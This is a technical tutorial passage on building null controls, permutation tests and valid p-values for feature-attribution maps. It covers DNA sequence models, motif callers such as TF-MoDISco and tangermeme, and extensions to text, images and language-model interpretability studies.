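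A track has only as many rotations as it has positions. *A Cyclic Permutation Approach to Removing Spatial Dependency* therefore used all $n-1$ shifts of a genome with $n$ genes. A 512-letter window has 512 rotations, including the original, so its p-value cannot fall below about 0.002. Nearby rotations also give almost the same overlap, which leaves far fewer than 512 independent comparisons. Rotating many windows independently and averaging the results gives a much finer null distribution.

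Circular shifts fail when some positions differ systematically from others. In the bell-curve example, a rotated 19-letter frame covers 3.7% of the motif on average, so a method that always flags the centre appears to do five times better than chance. Swapping maps between windows is the better control in this case. Long shifts along a chromosome also ignore regional differences in density, so shifting within smaller segments is safer, although it allows fewer arrangements.

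Missing data cause a similar problem, because a rotation can move high scores into assembly gaps. *Soft Sweeps Are the Dominant Mode of Adaptation in the Human Genome*, a study of natural selection, avoided this by shuffling runs of neighbouring windows that had the same label. It kept the length of every run and placed the runs only where there were enough data. Shuffling changes the order of the runs, so it can lose larger-scale clustering.

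Regular patterns can make the test too conservative. In protein-coding DNA, for example, both the scores and the annotation might mark every third letter. One rotation in three then restores the original alignment, so the p-value for a single sequence cannot fall below about 1/3, however strong the association. Rotating many sequences independently removes this limit, because random shifts rarely restore the alignment in all of them.

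## Computing attributions on null inputs

Flanking controls, positional nulls and circular shifts all work with a finished attribution map. To measure how often a model and an attribution method produce a convincing map from composition alone, the analyst has to run both on inputs that lack the effect. A bias in any step between the sequence and the result can look like a discovery.

### The procedure

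1. Write down the claim, the test statistic and the flagging rule. The rule includes the threshold, the length of a flagged segment, the motif database and how close a match has to be.
2. Make one null input for every real input, for example a pair-preserving shuffle or a matched genomic window.
3. Run the trained model and the attribution method on the null inputs with the same settings.
4. Apply the same normalisation, threshold and motif matching.
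5. Compute the statistic over the whole null set. Repeat steps 2 to 4 many times and compare the real value with the resulting distribution.

If the statistic is an average over 200 windows, each null value must be one too. Scores from single null inputs vary about 14 times as much as such an average, so comparing against them would hide most real effects.

Motif matching illustrates why the whole pipeline has to run again. *Seqlet Calling and Downstream Analyses*, from tangermeme, a software package for analysing trained DNA models, compares flagged segments with 251 human motifs. If an analyst accepted any match with a p-value below 0.01, a meaningless segment would match 2.5 motifs on average. The code there applies no cut-off and names each segment after its closest motif, so even a segment of noise gets a name. Running null segments through the same matching shows how often each name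 turns up by chance.

Normalisation can remove the difference the analyst wants to test. By default, TF-MInDi's *tfmindi.pp.extract_seqlets*, a function for finding high-attribution segments, rescales each input's scores by their 99th percentile. Suppose a real input has a top score of 0.50 and a 99th percentile of 0.10, while a shuffled copy has 0.05 and 0.01. After rescaling, both have a top score of 5. A test on the rescaled scores can't detect that the model responded ten times as strongly to the real input. Rescaling only the real input would be worse, because the test would then compare 5 with 0.05.

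The analyst should also check that the pipeline can detect a real effect. *inMOTIFin* (Ferenc, Martini and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that generates sequences with chosen letter frequencies and inserts motifs at recorded positions. If the pipeline can't distinguish sequences with an inserted motif from those without it, a non-significant result on real data is little evidence that there is no effect.

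### Choosing a statistic

The highest window sum is the largest total attribution in any stretch of $w$ letters:

$$M = \max_s \sum_{i=s}^{s+w-1} a_i.$$

It suits the claim that something in the input strongly affects the model, but it doesn't show what that something is. As with flanks, the null inputs must be the same length as the real ones.

For a claim about a known site, the share of attribution inside an annotation $A$ is more direct:

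$$R = \frac{\sum_{i \in A} |a_i|}{\sum_i |a_i|}.$$

If every letter in a 512-letter window has the same score, a 19-letter motif receives 3.7% of the attribution. The motif's share is calculated from absolute values because positive and negative scores can cancel. Suppose the motif's scores are all positive and total 6, while the rest of the window has positive scores totalling 10 and negative scores totalling −15. The signed total is 1, so the motif's share would be 600%. With absolute values, it is 6/31, or 19%.

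Shuffling destroys the annotated motif, so the analyst measures the share of attribution in the shuffled copy at the coordinates the motif had in the original sequence. If the method assigns more attribution to the middle of every window, the shuffled copies will also have a high share there, and the comparison corrects for this bias.

The number of flagged segments is easy to understand but depends heavily on the threshold. If the flagging rule always marks the top 3% of each map, real and null inputs will have about the same number of flagged segments. It is safer to take the highest window sum from each of 1,000 null inputs and use the 99th percentile of those sums as a fixed cut-off. About 1% of further null inputs will then contain at least one flagged segment, and the analyst can compare that rate with the rate in real inputs.

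### How TF-MoDISco and tangermeme set thresholds

TF-MoDISco finds recurring motifs by collecting short segments with high attribution, called seqlets, and grouping similar ones. *Technical Note on Transcription Factor Motif Discovery from Importance Scores (TF-MoDISco)* (Shrikumar, Tian and colleagues, 2018) describes how version 0.5.6.5 selects seqlets. The program sums the attribution in sliding windows, and does the same for any null scores the user supplies, such as attributions computed on pair-preserving shuffles. It then estimates what proportion of windows at each score come from the null, and sets the threshold where this proportion falls to the false discovery rate (FDR), the share of false positives the user will accept.

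An earlier version used the proportion of null windows among everything above the threshold. According to the release notes, as copied by Safety CLI, this changed because windows just above the threshold can be much less reliable than the average flagged window. For example, if 10 of 100 flagged windows are there by chance, the overall rate is 10%, but if eight of those ten are among the 20 weakest windows, the rate for those 20 is 40%.

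When the user supplies no null scores, TF-MoDISco fits a curve to the real ones. It assumes that low scores are mostly noise, centres the scores on their most common value, fits an exponentially falling curve at each of 19 percentiles, and keeps the one that falls fastest. It treats positive and negative scores separately. Because the curve is fitted only to the real scores, it can't show how much they depend on sequence composition. If GC content raises the scores across a set of GC-rich sequences, for example, the curve does not show how much of that increase would remain after shuffling. The TF-MoDISco project page links to an example on the protein Nanog that uses an empirical null distribution instead.

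Whichever null it uses, the program then checks how many windows pass. If fewer than 3% or more than 20% do, it ignores the FDR target and moves the threshold to bring the share within those limits. kundajelab's *Releases* describes this as percentile-based thresholding. Since at least 3% of windows pass by default, even attributions on shuffled sequences would produce some seqlets, so finding them is not evidence that the model has learned anything.

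tangermeme has its own version of this method and a newer one, the recursive caller. According to tangermeme's *seqlet* documentation, the recursive caller adds up the attribution over every span of 4 to 25 letters and compares each sum with those of other spans of the same length. The p-value reflects how far out in that distribution the sum lies. A span counts as a seqlet if its p-value is below the threshold and the same is true of every shorter span inside it, down to four letters.

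Neither function accepts null scores, so both must estimate the background from the maps they are testing. The recursive caller's p-value therefore measures how unusual a span is within those maps. Roughly 1% of spans get a p-value below 0.01 even if the maps are pure noise.

| Method | Source of the background | Default cut-off | Limits on the share of windows that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| TF-MoDISco 0.5.6.5 | The user's null scores, or a curve fitted to the real scores | FDR chosen by the user | 3% to 20% |
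| tangermeme, TF-MoDISco method | The scores under test | FDR of 0.2 | 3% to 20% |
| tangermeme, recursive method | The scores under test | p-value of 0.01 | None |
| TF-MInDi, default method | The scores under test, after smoothing and rescaling | p-value of 0.05 | None |

Defaults also differ between packages that run the same algorithm. CREsted runs TF-MoDISco with an FDR of 0.05, while tangermeme's version uses 0.2.

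tangermeme's *Tutorial A4* shows how misleading a within-map p-value can be. It inserts three motifs into one random sequence of 2,000 letters. The recursive caller finds all three, along with two spans that have slightly negative attribution. One of those two has by far the smallest p-value, $5 \times 10^{-15}$, while the strongest inserted motif has 0.0048. The tutorial attributes the negative calls to the background, which comes from a single sequence with few negative spans. On the same sequence the TF-MoDISco method calls 19 seqlets. Their total attribution drops from 0.62 for the third to 0.15 for the fourth, and the tutorial regards those after the third as false positives.

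In a larger simulation in *Tangermeme*, Schreiber (2026) inserted the MYC motif CACGTG into the centre of 100 random sequences. Both callers also flagged segments elsewhere, and the TF-MoDISco method covered much more of each sequence. Schreiber notes that this is acceptable for TF-MoDISco because its later steps discard weak seqlets. Some of the extra calls may be correct, since a random sequence of 2,114 letters with equal letter frequencies contains another 0.5 copies of CACGTG on average.

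In its analysis of the promoter of the gene *PLD6*, tangermeme describes using other MYC peaks as the background, but the code shown computes attributions for 100 regions and keeps only those for *PLD6*. The p-values therefore compare each span with the rest of the same promoter. Keeping the other 99 regions would have made the p-values more stable, but it would not have produced a null without MYC binding, because those regions are MYC peaks too.

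These tools locate segments well. *A scalable approach to investigating sequence-to-function predictions from personal genomes* uses them sensibly, keeping seqlets with p-values below 0.005, clustering them, and testing the clusters for enrichment separately. To test whether the segments exceed chance, the analyst still has to run null inputs through the same caller.

### Rerunning the model or keeping the map

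The procedure above is a rerun design because it computes new attributions on null inputs. A fixed-map design keeps the real attribution map and compares flagged regions with unflagged regions that match them in GC content, position or other properties. In *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain*, Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues (2022) similarly distinguish quality measures that require only a finished map from those that require rerunning the attribution method.

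Recomputing attributions on null inputs can show that a result depends on the real order of the letters. The null maps include noise peaks, edge effects and any preference for the centre of the window, so these can't produce a false positive unless they differ between real and null inputs. A significant result may still come from structure other than the motif, such as a repeat that shuffling breaks up. This design also takes more compute and assumes that the model behaves sensibly on null inputs.

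With a fixed map, the model processes only real inputs, and the analyst can use published attributions without having the model. The comparison shows whether flagged regions contain the motif more often than similar regions with lower scores, but not what the attribution method would flag if no motif were present. Real motifs that the model ignores raise the rate in the unflagged regions, which reduces the measured difference.

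The rerun and fixed-map designs can give different results. Shuffling whole windows breaks up the GC-rich patches that the GC-only classifier flags, so a rerun design could wrongly suggest that the classifier recognises SP1. A fixed-map comparison with unflagged regions of equal GC content would avoid this error.

A fixed-map design can mislead when a method always highlights the middle of the window, because the comparison misses this bias unless the analyst also matches position. A rerun design exposes the bias because its null maps have it too.

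### An invented example with 200 flagged windows

The numbers in this example are invented. An analyst has 200 flagged windows, far enough apart to be independent, and finds the SP1 motif in 46 of them, or 23%. The motif also appears in 8% of random genomic windows and in 19% of unflagged windows with the same GC content.

With $n$ flagged windows, $k$ of them containing the motif, and a background rate of $p_0$, the enrichment and the z-score are

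$$\text{enrichment} = \frac{k/n}{p_0}, \qquad z = \frac{k - np_0}{\sqrt{np_0(1-p_0)}}.$$

| Background | Rate | Expected in 200 windows | Enrichment | z | One-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random windows | 8% | 16 | 2.9 | 7.8 | Below one in a billion |
| GC-matched windows | 19% | 38 | 1.2 | 1.4 | About 0.09 |

The flagged set has 30 more motif-containing windows than expected from random windows. GC content alone accounts for 22 of them. The remaining eight are only weak evidence that the model has learned anything specific to SP1. The 95% confidence interval for the enrichment over the matched background is about 0.9 to 1.5. If the true motif rate in flagged windows were 23%, the analyst would need roughly 620 flagged windows for an 80% chance of a one-sided p-value below 0.05.

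The calculation treats the background rates as exact. If the 19% came from only 200 matched windows, z would fall to 1.0. With ten matched windows for every flagged one, z would be 1.4 again, so a large background removes most of the uncertainty from estimating its rate.

The comparison with random windows is still useful for choosing where to test SP1 binding. The flagged windows contain the motif nearly three times as often as random ones, whatever the reason. But a laboratory could probably do almost as well by choosing windows with high GC content, without using the model.

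### When predictions collapse on null inputs

A rerun design is hardest to interpret when the model's predictions are much lower on null inputs than on real ones. In methods such as integrated gradients, the scores add up to the difference between the predictions for the input and the reference, so a lower prediction usually means a smaller total attribution.

Suppose a real window has a total attribution of 5 and a shuffled copy has a total of 0.5, with 40% of each total at the coordinates the motif occupies in the real window. The sums at those coordinates are 2.0 and 0.2, so the real window exceeds the null tenfold even though its attribution is no more concentrated there. A test based on the sum, or on the highest window sum, mostly detects that the model distinguishes real from shuffled DNA, which the analyst could have learned from the predictions.

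Using the share of attribution removes the difference in scale but doesn't fully solve the problem, because a map with almost no signal is mostly noise. Noise spreads widely, so the share at any particular site tends towards its chance value, and a real map that concentrates on anything near the motif will exceed that value.

The analyst should therefore plot the predictions for real and null inputs before looking at any attributions. If the two sets of predictions barely overlap, the analyst can draw null inputs from unbound genomic windows that match in both GC content and prediction. Such windows are scarce, and some will be binding sites that the experiment missed. Using them also narrows the claim to whether attributions highlight the motif more often in bound windows than in unbound windows with the same prediction. If there are too few matched windows, a fixed-map design is the better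 choice.

Small mutations disturb the prediction less than a complete shuffle does. In *Uncovering the Mechanistic Landscape of Regulatory DNA with Deep Learning*, Seitz, McCandlish and colleagues typically made 100,000 copies of a sequence, giving each letter a 10% chance of changing. They then computed an attribution map for every copy. Parts of the map that resembled binding sites disappeared when key letters changed. A more diffuse signal remained in nearly all copies, and at the promoter of the gene *PPIF* it correlated with GC content. Subtracting this signal made the motifs clearer.

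These copies would make a poor null for motif content because GGGCGG is still intact in 53% of them, but they provide direct evidence that composition contributes to real attribution maps. Seitz and colleagues think the diffuse signal reflects real biology, because it was nearly identical across attribution methods and similar in models trained on two different measurements of DNA accessibility.

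### Shuffled reference inputs in DeepLIFT

DeepLIFT compares each network unit's activity on the real input with its activity on a reference input. It then passes the differences back through the network to give every input letter an attribution score. As with integrated gradients, the scores add up to the difference between the network's predictions on the two inputs.

Prakash, Shrikumar and Kundaje, in *Towards More Realistic Simulated Datasets for Benchmarking Deep Learning Models*, compared several references for DNA. One is all zeros. Another gives every position the average letter frequencies, which at 40% GC are 0.3 for A and T and 0.2 for C and G. The third is a set of pair-preserving shuffles of the input, with the scores averaged over the set. They tested these on simulated sequences with motifs inserted at known positions. Multiple shuffled references consistently located the motifs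 better than the other two, with little gain beyond 20 shuffles.

Shuffled references are therefore a good default, but they do not supply a significance test. With $K$ shuffles $x'_1, \dots, x'_K$, the scores satisfy

$$\sum_i a_i = F(x) - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} F(x'_k).$$

Like any random reference inputs, the $K$ shuffles are used only to compute one set of scores for the real input. The variation in scores between references measures how much the result depends on the choice of reference, not how high the scores would be for an input without the motif.

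*MORC3 represses a tandem repeat enhancer to regulate interferon* used 20 shuffled copies of each input as references for computing attributions, but the shuffles had no separate role in setting the threshold for seqlets. It found seqlets with tangermeme's version of the TF-MoDISco method, which received only the finished attributions. The paper set the limits on the passing share of windows to 0% and 100%, so the FDR target alone determined the threshold and the program was not forced to flag 3% of windows.

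To test a real input's attributions, the analyst uses a shuffled copy of it as the input, generates new shuffled references for the copy, and reruns the complete analysis. The copy and its references are random draws from the same set of arrangements, so the copy's total attribution is zero on average. A real input's total is above zero whenever the model gives it a higher prediction than its shuffles, so testing the total only tests the prediction. The highest window sum and the share of attribution inside an annotation are more informative, because even a copy whose total is zero has peaks.

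The computing time is often manageable. A hundred null copies of 200 windows, with 20 references each, require 400,000 comparisons between an input and a reference. In tangermeme's example, a small network for MYC binding completed about 199,000 such comparisons in ten minutes on a graphics processor, so 400,000 would take around 20 minutes at that rate. A model a hundred times slower would need more than a day, and the analyst might have to use fewer copies.

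### Carrying the design to text

Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Researchers often claim that the tokens an attribution method flags are the ones a person would consider relevant, for example that a model rating film reviews relies on words expressing an opinion. Uniform random scores are the easiest control to build, but a weak one. Much of English text is words like "the" and "of", so randomly flagged tokens will rarely be opinion words. Any method that tends to flag rarer words or adjectives will beat this control, even if it has no information about which ones express an opinion.

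A fixed-map design can match each flagged word with an unflagged one of similar frequency, position and word class. Frequency matters because rare words may receive unusual scores for reasons unrelated to their meaning, and position matters because reviews often end with a verdict. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 36% of flagged words are on a list of opinion words, compared with 6% of random words and 24% of matched adjectives and adverbs. The enrichment is then sixfold relative to random words but 1.5-fold relative to matched words.

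The analyst should match whole words even when the model splits them into several tokens. If "disappointing" is split into three tokens, counting each one separately makes one flagged word look like three successes.

In a rerun design, shuffling the letters of a DNA sequence usually destroys its motifs, but shuffling the words of a review keeps every opinion word. Word shuffles can therefore test whether attributions depend on word order, as they should in "not good", but not whether the opinion words themselves matter. To test that, the analyst has to replace the opinion words with neutral words of the same class and similar frequency. For example, "the acting was dreadful" could become "the acting was televised", but not "the acting was wooden", because "wooden" is also an opinion about acting. Replacements can produce odd sentences, so the analyst needs to compare the predictions here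 too.

### Carrying the design to images

For images, the usual claim is that the attribution falls on the object the model is meant to recognise. Photographers tend to place objects near the centre, and objects often contain more edges than the sky or wall behind them. A method that highlights central areas with many edges will therefore find many objects without using anything the model has learned about them.

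In another invented example, the object covers 20% of each photograph, and 50% of the flagged pixels fall on it. Uniform random maps would put 20% of flagged pixels on the object, which gives an enrichment of 2.5. Swapping maps between photographs preserves their bias towards the centre and puts 40% on the object, so the enrichment falls to 1.25. If the baseline is instead unflagged patches with similar locations and edge density, and 47% of them fall on the object, the enrichment is about 1.06.

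Uniform random maps are also too lenient because they scatter single pixels, while real maps usually form patches. Ignoring this clustering makes the null distribution too narrow, as it does with clustered letters in DNA. Moving whole patches or swapping whole maps preserves the clustering.

Rerunning the model on altered images carries the same risk as using shuffled DNA. Gevaert and colleagues explain that masking pixels can create artificial fine detail and push an image outside the range of the training data, where the model's output may be arbitrary. For this reason, they mask no more than 15% of the image in the measure that removes the most important pixels step by step. Cutting a photograph into squares and shuffling them is even more disruptive. Shuffling 16-pixel squares in a 224-pixel image creates 26 straight seams, each of which may look like an edge.

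A benchmark by Yang and Kim, which Gevaert and colleagues describe, offers a way to avoid altered null images. Yang and Kim paste objects from one image collection into scenes from another and train a model to classify either the object or the scene. An analyst can give the same picture to an object classifier and a scene classifier and compare the share of attribution on the object. Because the image is the same, location and edge density cannot explain a much larger share in the object classifier's map. The comparison requires two trained models and artificial pictures, so it is better for checking an attribution method than for testing a claim about an existing model.

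For ordinary photographs, a map of edge density is an additional control that needs little computation and no model. The analyst flags as many pixels in it as in the attribution map and counts how many fall on the object. As with GC content, matching edge density exactly can remove part of the effect, because the model may use an object's outline and texture to recognise it.

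## From null distribution to valid p-values

Once the analyst has a set of null values, from shuffled inputs, matched windows or rotated maps, the p-value comes from counting. Let $B$ be the number of null draws and $b$ the number whose test statistic is at least as large as the observed one. The Monte Carlo p-value is

$$p = \frac{b+1}{B+1}.$$

If 12 of 999 null draws reach the observed value, $p$ is 13/1,000, or 0.013.

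### Why the formula adds one

If the null hypothesis is true, the observed value is one more draw from the null distribution. Without ties, it is equally likely to hold any rank among the $B+1$ values, so it exceeds all $B$ null draws with probability $1/(B+1)$. When it does, $b/B$, the share of null draws at least as large as the observed value, is zero, and no correction for multiple testing can raise a p-value of zero. Phipson and Smyth (2010) discuss this problem in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*.

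The error grows with the number of tests. Suppose an analyst tests 268 motifs with 999 draws each, and none has any real association with the attributions. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold of 0.05 by 268, which should keep the chance of any false positive below 5%. But each motif has a 1 in 1,000 chance of scoring higher than all its null draws, in which case $b/B$ gives it a p-value of zero and it passes the correction. If the tests are independent, this happens to at least one motif 23.5% of the time.

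With the added one, the p-value cannot fall below $1/(B+1)$, so the analyst needs at least 5,359 draws to reach the threshold of 0.05/268, or about 0.00019. With exactly that many, a motif fails if even one null draw reaches the observed value, because that draw doubles the p-value. A motif whose exact p-value is 0.0001 would fail 41% of the time with 5,359 draws and about 5% of the time with 53,599. The analyst can use the same null inputs for all 268 motifs, so the attributions need computing only once per draw.

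A finite number of draws also leaves some uncertainty about the p-value that unlimited draws would give. For 12 out of 999, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.006 to 0.021. More draws narrow this interval but add no information about the real inputs.

### What exchangeability requires

The ranking argument holds only if the observed value and the null values are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely under the null hypothesis. They can be dependent, but must come from the same procedure. Suppose an analyst tries four attribution methods on the real inputs, keeps the one that covers the motif best, and runs only that method on the null inputs. If the four results are independent, the chance of a false positive at the 0.05 level rises to 18.5%. Running all four methods in every null draw and keeping the best result restores exchangeability.

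Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026), in *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, built a test in which the exchangeable items are explicit. They studied attention heads, the components of a language model that carry information between positions in a text. Each prompt contained 200 letters, either 50 Bs and 150 Cs or the reverse, and they measured how much the number of Bs changed the model's preference between two answer words. They paired each low-count prompt with a high-count one. If the count makes no difference, the labels "low" and "high" are interchangeable within a pair, so each null trial swaps the labels in each pair with probability one half.

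This works only when the pairs are distinct. In three of Li and colleagues' four letter orders, such as all the Bs before all the Cs, a given count allows only one prompt. Copying the resulting pair 48 times still gives only one distinct pair, which has two possible labellings. They therefore required at least eight distinct pairs and reported a p-value only for randomly ordered letters. They also gave every copy of a pair the same swap.

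### Choosing the independent unit

A p-value can be much too small if the analyst permutes items that depend on one another. The right unit to permute depends on how widely the claim is meant to apply.

| Claim | Independent unit | Common mistake |
|---|---|---|
| This map aligns with the annotations in this sequence | A cluster of high-scoring positions | Treating each letter as independent |
| This model's maps find the motif in sequences of this kind | A genomic locus | Counting overlapping windows separately |
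| Networks trained in this way find the motif | A training run | Counting windows scored by one network as separate runs |

Suppose an analyst cuts four overlapping windows from each of 100 loci and finds the motif in 100 of the 400 windows, against a background rate of 20%. Treating the windows as independent gives a z-score of 2.5 and a p-value of 0.006. If the four windows at a locus always agree, there are only 100 independent observations, and 25 of them contain the motif, which gives a z-score of 1.25 and a p-value of 0.11. Keeping one window per locus, or permuting whole loci, avoids counting the same evidence repeatedly.

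Training runs are usually the scarcest unit. Suppose five networks trained from different random weights all score above their own nulls. If each would do so half the time by chance, the p-value is 1/32, or 0.031, regardless of how many windows each network processed. Scoring thousands of windows with one network cannot replace the other four runs, because runs can differ considerably in how well they recover a motif.

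Repeating a deterministic analysis adds no information either. Li and colleagues ran their main experiment five times, and the standard deviation was zero for the three fixed letter orders. The inputs were identical each time, so, as they point out, this agreement does not show that the result would hold for new prompts.

### Testing many motifs or positions

At a threshold of 0.05, 268 tests with no real effect produce about 13 false positives on average. The Bonferroni correction keeps the chance of any false positive at or below 0.05 however the tests are correlated, but it can be very strict when tests are correlated. Holm's method gives the same guarantee and never rejects fewer hypotheses. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/268, the next with 0.05/267, and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold.

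Analysts who can accept some false positives often control the false discovery rate with the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. They sort the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest, find the largest $k$ for which

$$p_{(k)} \le \frac{kq}{m},$$

and report the first $k$ as discoveries, where $q$ is the target rate. Resolution matters here too. With 268 motifs, 999 draws and $q = 0.05$, the smallest possible p-value of 0.001 passes only if at least six motifs reach it. One or two real motifs would go unreported, no matter how strong they were.

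*Beware of counter-intuitive levels of false discoveries in datasets with strong intra-correlations* (Kanduri et al., 2025) shows that the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure can report very large numbers of false positives when features are strongly dependent, because the false discovery rate is an average over many datasets. In the extreme case, if 1,000 tests with no real effect are perfectly correlated, the procedure reports nothing in 95% of datasets and all 1,000 tests in the other 5%. The average rate is 5%, as intended, but a researcher with one of the unlucky datasets sees 1,000 false discoveries that appear to support each other.

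Attribution maps can produce many false discoveries at once because neighbouring positions, overlapping windows and similar motifs are correlated. Kanduri and colleagues recommend synthetic null data as a negative control. For attributions, this means running the whole analysis, including the multiple-testing correction, on null inputs and counting the discoveries. The analyst should look at the full spread of counts across runs, since an average of 50 could come from 50 false discoveries in every run or from 1,000 in one run out of 20 and none in the rest.

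### Regions chosen because they scored highest

Analysts often look at a map first and then test the region that stands out. An ordinary test is then invalid because it assumes the analyst chose the region without seeing the scores. Suppose a map consists of 512 independent scores drawn from a standard normal distribution, so it contains only noise. If the analyst tests the highest-scoring position as though it were the only one, half of all such maps give a p-value below 0.0014.

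One remedy is to compare the highest score with other highest scores. The analyst records the maximum over all candidate regions in each null draw, and uses these maxima as the null distribution. For region $j$ with observed statistic $T_j$, the p-value is

$$p_j = \frac{1 + \#\{\text{null draws with } \max_i T_i \ge T_j\}}{B+1}.$$

For the median noise map above, this p-value is about 0.5. It also corrects for testing every position. When scores are correlated, it is usually less strict than Bonferroni because the null maps have the same correlation.

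Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, used a null of maxima to search the internal features of Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model. A sparse autoencoder rewrites the model's internal activity as a long list of features, each active on relatively few inputs. They had noticed that the model tends to use philosophical words when asked what fascinates it. For each of about 32,000 features, they compared average activity in answers containing those words with average activity in answers to practical requests, such as one for a soup recipe. The largest difference was 31.55. They then shuffled the answers between groups 200 times and recorded the largest difference each time. These maxima averaged 1.43, with a 95% range of 0.60 to 3.34, and none reached 31.55. The p-value is therefore 1/201, just below 0.005.

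The same null maxima can be used to test any other feature. The top feature in the main ranking, which uses a different score, had a difference of only 11.87, but that is still far above the range of the null maxima.

Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen did not use that ranking score for the null because it divides each difference by the standard deviation across features, and random labels shrink the standard deviation along with the differences. For example, a real difference of 30 with a standard deviation of 1 gives a score of 30, while a null difference of 1.4 with a standard deviation of 0.04 gives 35. Like the rescaled attribution maps in the previous section, such scores can hide a large effect.

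A weakness of their test is that it permutes answers as if they were all independent, when they came from 40 prompts with 100 answers each. If half of the variance in a feature's activity comes from differences between prompts, the difference between two groups of 20 prompts has a standard deviation about seven times what this permutation implies. A value 22 times the null mean would probably remain significant under a permutation of whole prompts, but only running one would confirm it.

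Even a valid p-value here would show only that some features are more active in philosophical answers than in practical ones, which is unsurprising. It would not show that a feature's label is right. In one case, the texts that most activated a feature suggested that it represented disclaimers about being an AI. But artificially raising its activity by a moderate amount replaced the disclaimers with a contemplative voice, although only a minority of those answers were fully coherent.

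### Rerunning the search in every null trial

When the analyst reaches a result through several steps, the general remedy is to repeat every step on each null dataset, because a simple maximum isn't enough.

Li and colleagues searched the 384 attention heads of Pythia-410M for a small set that carries the effect of the letter count. They ranked the heads by attribution and kept 192, tested each of those separately and kept 48, then added heads to the set one at a time, up to a maximum of 12. A set scores higher if removing it shrinks the effect of the count, and if replacing its heads' outputs with averages from prompts with the other count reproduces the effect. They repeated the whole search in each of 99 null trials, with the labels swapped at random. The real data scored 2.69 and no null trial scored as high, so the p-value is 1/100.

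With 99 trials, the smallest possible p-value is 0.01, which occurs when no null trial reaches the observed score. The 95% interval for the chance that a null trial reaches that score is then 0 to 3.7%. The test is still valid at the 0.01 level because the formula already accounts for the number of trials.

The small p-value reflects both the model's response to the count and the chosen heads' role in that response, so it is not specific to those heads. The statistic cannot exceed the size of the count's effect in the data, and random label swaps largely cancel that effect. Null trials therefore score low partly because they contain little effect for any heads to carry. The model's response to the count could by itself explain much of the gap between the observed and null scores.

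A comparison with random heads from the same layers is better evidence for the chosen heads. In their main experiment with randomly ordered letters, removing the chosen heads eliminated 87% of the count's effect on average, compared with 7% for random sets. They scored the heads on different prompts from those used in the search, so the advantage of searching does not explain a gap this large.

### Selective inference for a single image

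Using separate data for the search and the test is often the easiest remedy. But Shiraishi, Miwa and colleagues (2023) point out in *Bounded P-values in Parametric Programming-based Selective Inference* that this leaves less data for each step and cannot assess a single instance. For example, a doctor who wants to know whether the highlighted region of one scan is meaningful has no separate data for the test.

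Selective inference instead corrects for the choice by computing the p-value only over datasets in which the same procedure would have selected the same region. Suppose a test statistic follows a standard normal distribution under the null hypothesis, and its observed value is 2.5. The ordinary two-sided p-value is 0.012. Suppose also that the network would have highlighted this region only if the statistic was above 2. Under the null hypothesis, values above 2 have probability 0.0228 and values of at least 2.5 have probability 0.0062, so the selective p-value is 0.0062/0.0228, or 0.27.

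Miwa, Duy and Takeuchi (2023), in *Valid P-Value for Deep Learning-Driven Salient Region*, worked out this calculation for image networks. They treat an image as a fixed signal $s$ plus random noise, and do the same for a reference image, such as a scan from a healthy person. The salient region $M$ contains every pixel whose attribution reaches a chosen threshold. Their main null hypothesis is that the average signal in this region is the same in both images:

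$$\frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{i \in M} s_i = \frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{i \in M} s_i^{\text{ref}}.$$

To find which datasets lead to the same region, the method varies the difference between the two averages and holds everything else about the images fixed, which reduces the problem to a search along a line. The network's calculations are linear on each of many short stretches of this line, so the method can compute exactly where the salient region changes. The stretches that produce the original region define the truncated distribution for the p-value.

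The method depends on strong assumptions:

- The noise in each pixel is normal, has the same known variance, and is independent of the noise in other pixels. Analysts can estimate the variance from separate data.
- The network and the attribution method consist of piecewise linear operations.
- The analyst fixes the network, the attribution method and the threshold in advance.

When these assumptions held in simulations, the method kept false positives near the intended 5%, while the ordinary test did not. It also detected more real signals than a Bonferroni correction for all $2^n$ possible regions of an $n$-pixel image. In one brain scan without a tumour, the ordinary p-value rounded to 0.00 and the selective one was 0.78. In a scan with a tumour, the selective p-value was 0.0002. The simulations are better evidence than these two scans that the method controls errors. Noise in real scans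 may well be correlated between neighbouring pixels.

The hypothesis is about the signal in the image, not the model's reliance on it. A network could highlight a region for a bad reason, and the p-value would still be small if that region differed from the healthy scan. The general framework also allows other comparisons, because Shiraishi and colleagues write the null hypothesis as $\eta^\top \mu = 0$, where $\mu$ is the signal and $\eta$ is a set of weights that may depend on the selected region. Positive weights inside the region and negative weights outside it would compare the average signal in the two areas, but the hypothesis would still be about the input.

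The search along the line can be slow, so Shiraishi and colleagues calculate upper and lower bounds on the p-value from the part already searched. The program can stop once both bounds are on the same side of 0.05. The method does not apply directly to DNA, because a sequence of letters is not a signal with normally distributed noise.

### Replacing one feature at a time

The conditional randomisation test replaces one feature with random draws from its distribution given all the other features. Suppose a model predicts a binding score of 0.90 for a 512-letter window with a CTCF site. The analyst replaces the site's 19 letters with 999 draws from a second model, which predicts missing DNA from the surrounding sequence. If four of the altered windows score at least 0.90, the p-value is (4 + 1)/(999 + 1), or 0.005. This is evidence that the site raises the prediction more than typical letters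 in the same context would.

The other 493 letters stay the same, so the altered windows look much more natural than complete shuffles. Matching GC content is unnecessary if the second model accounts for it. But the p-value is only as reliable as that model. If it fills a GC-rich promoter with ordinary AT-rich DNA, the test partly measures the effect of GC content. The test also loses power when the context almost determines the feature. Inside an exact repeat, for example, most draws would reproduce the original letters.

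*Panning for Gold* (Candès, Fan and colleagues, 2018) introduced the test to find out whether a feature adds information about a real outcome beyond what the other features provide. A trained network may ignore such a feature, or rely on one that adds no information. The analyst therefore has to decide whether to test features against the protein's measured binding or the model's prediction.

Miwa and colleagues describe an earlier method by Burns and colleagues (2020) that tests a model's predictions in a similar way, by replacing features with plausible alternatives. To limit the number of tests, the method considers only regions chosen by a human expert or an object detector. Miwa and colleagues object that this reintroduces selection bias, because the choice depends on the image. A region that a detector picked because it contains a dog isn't exchangeable with replacements that may not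 contain one.

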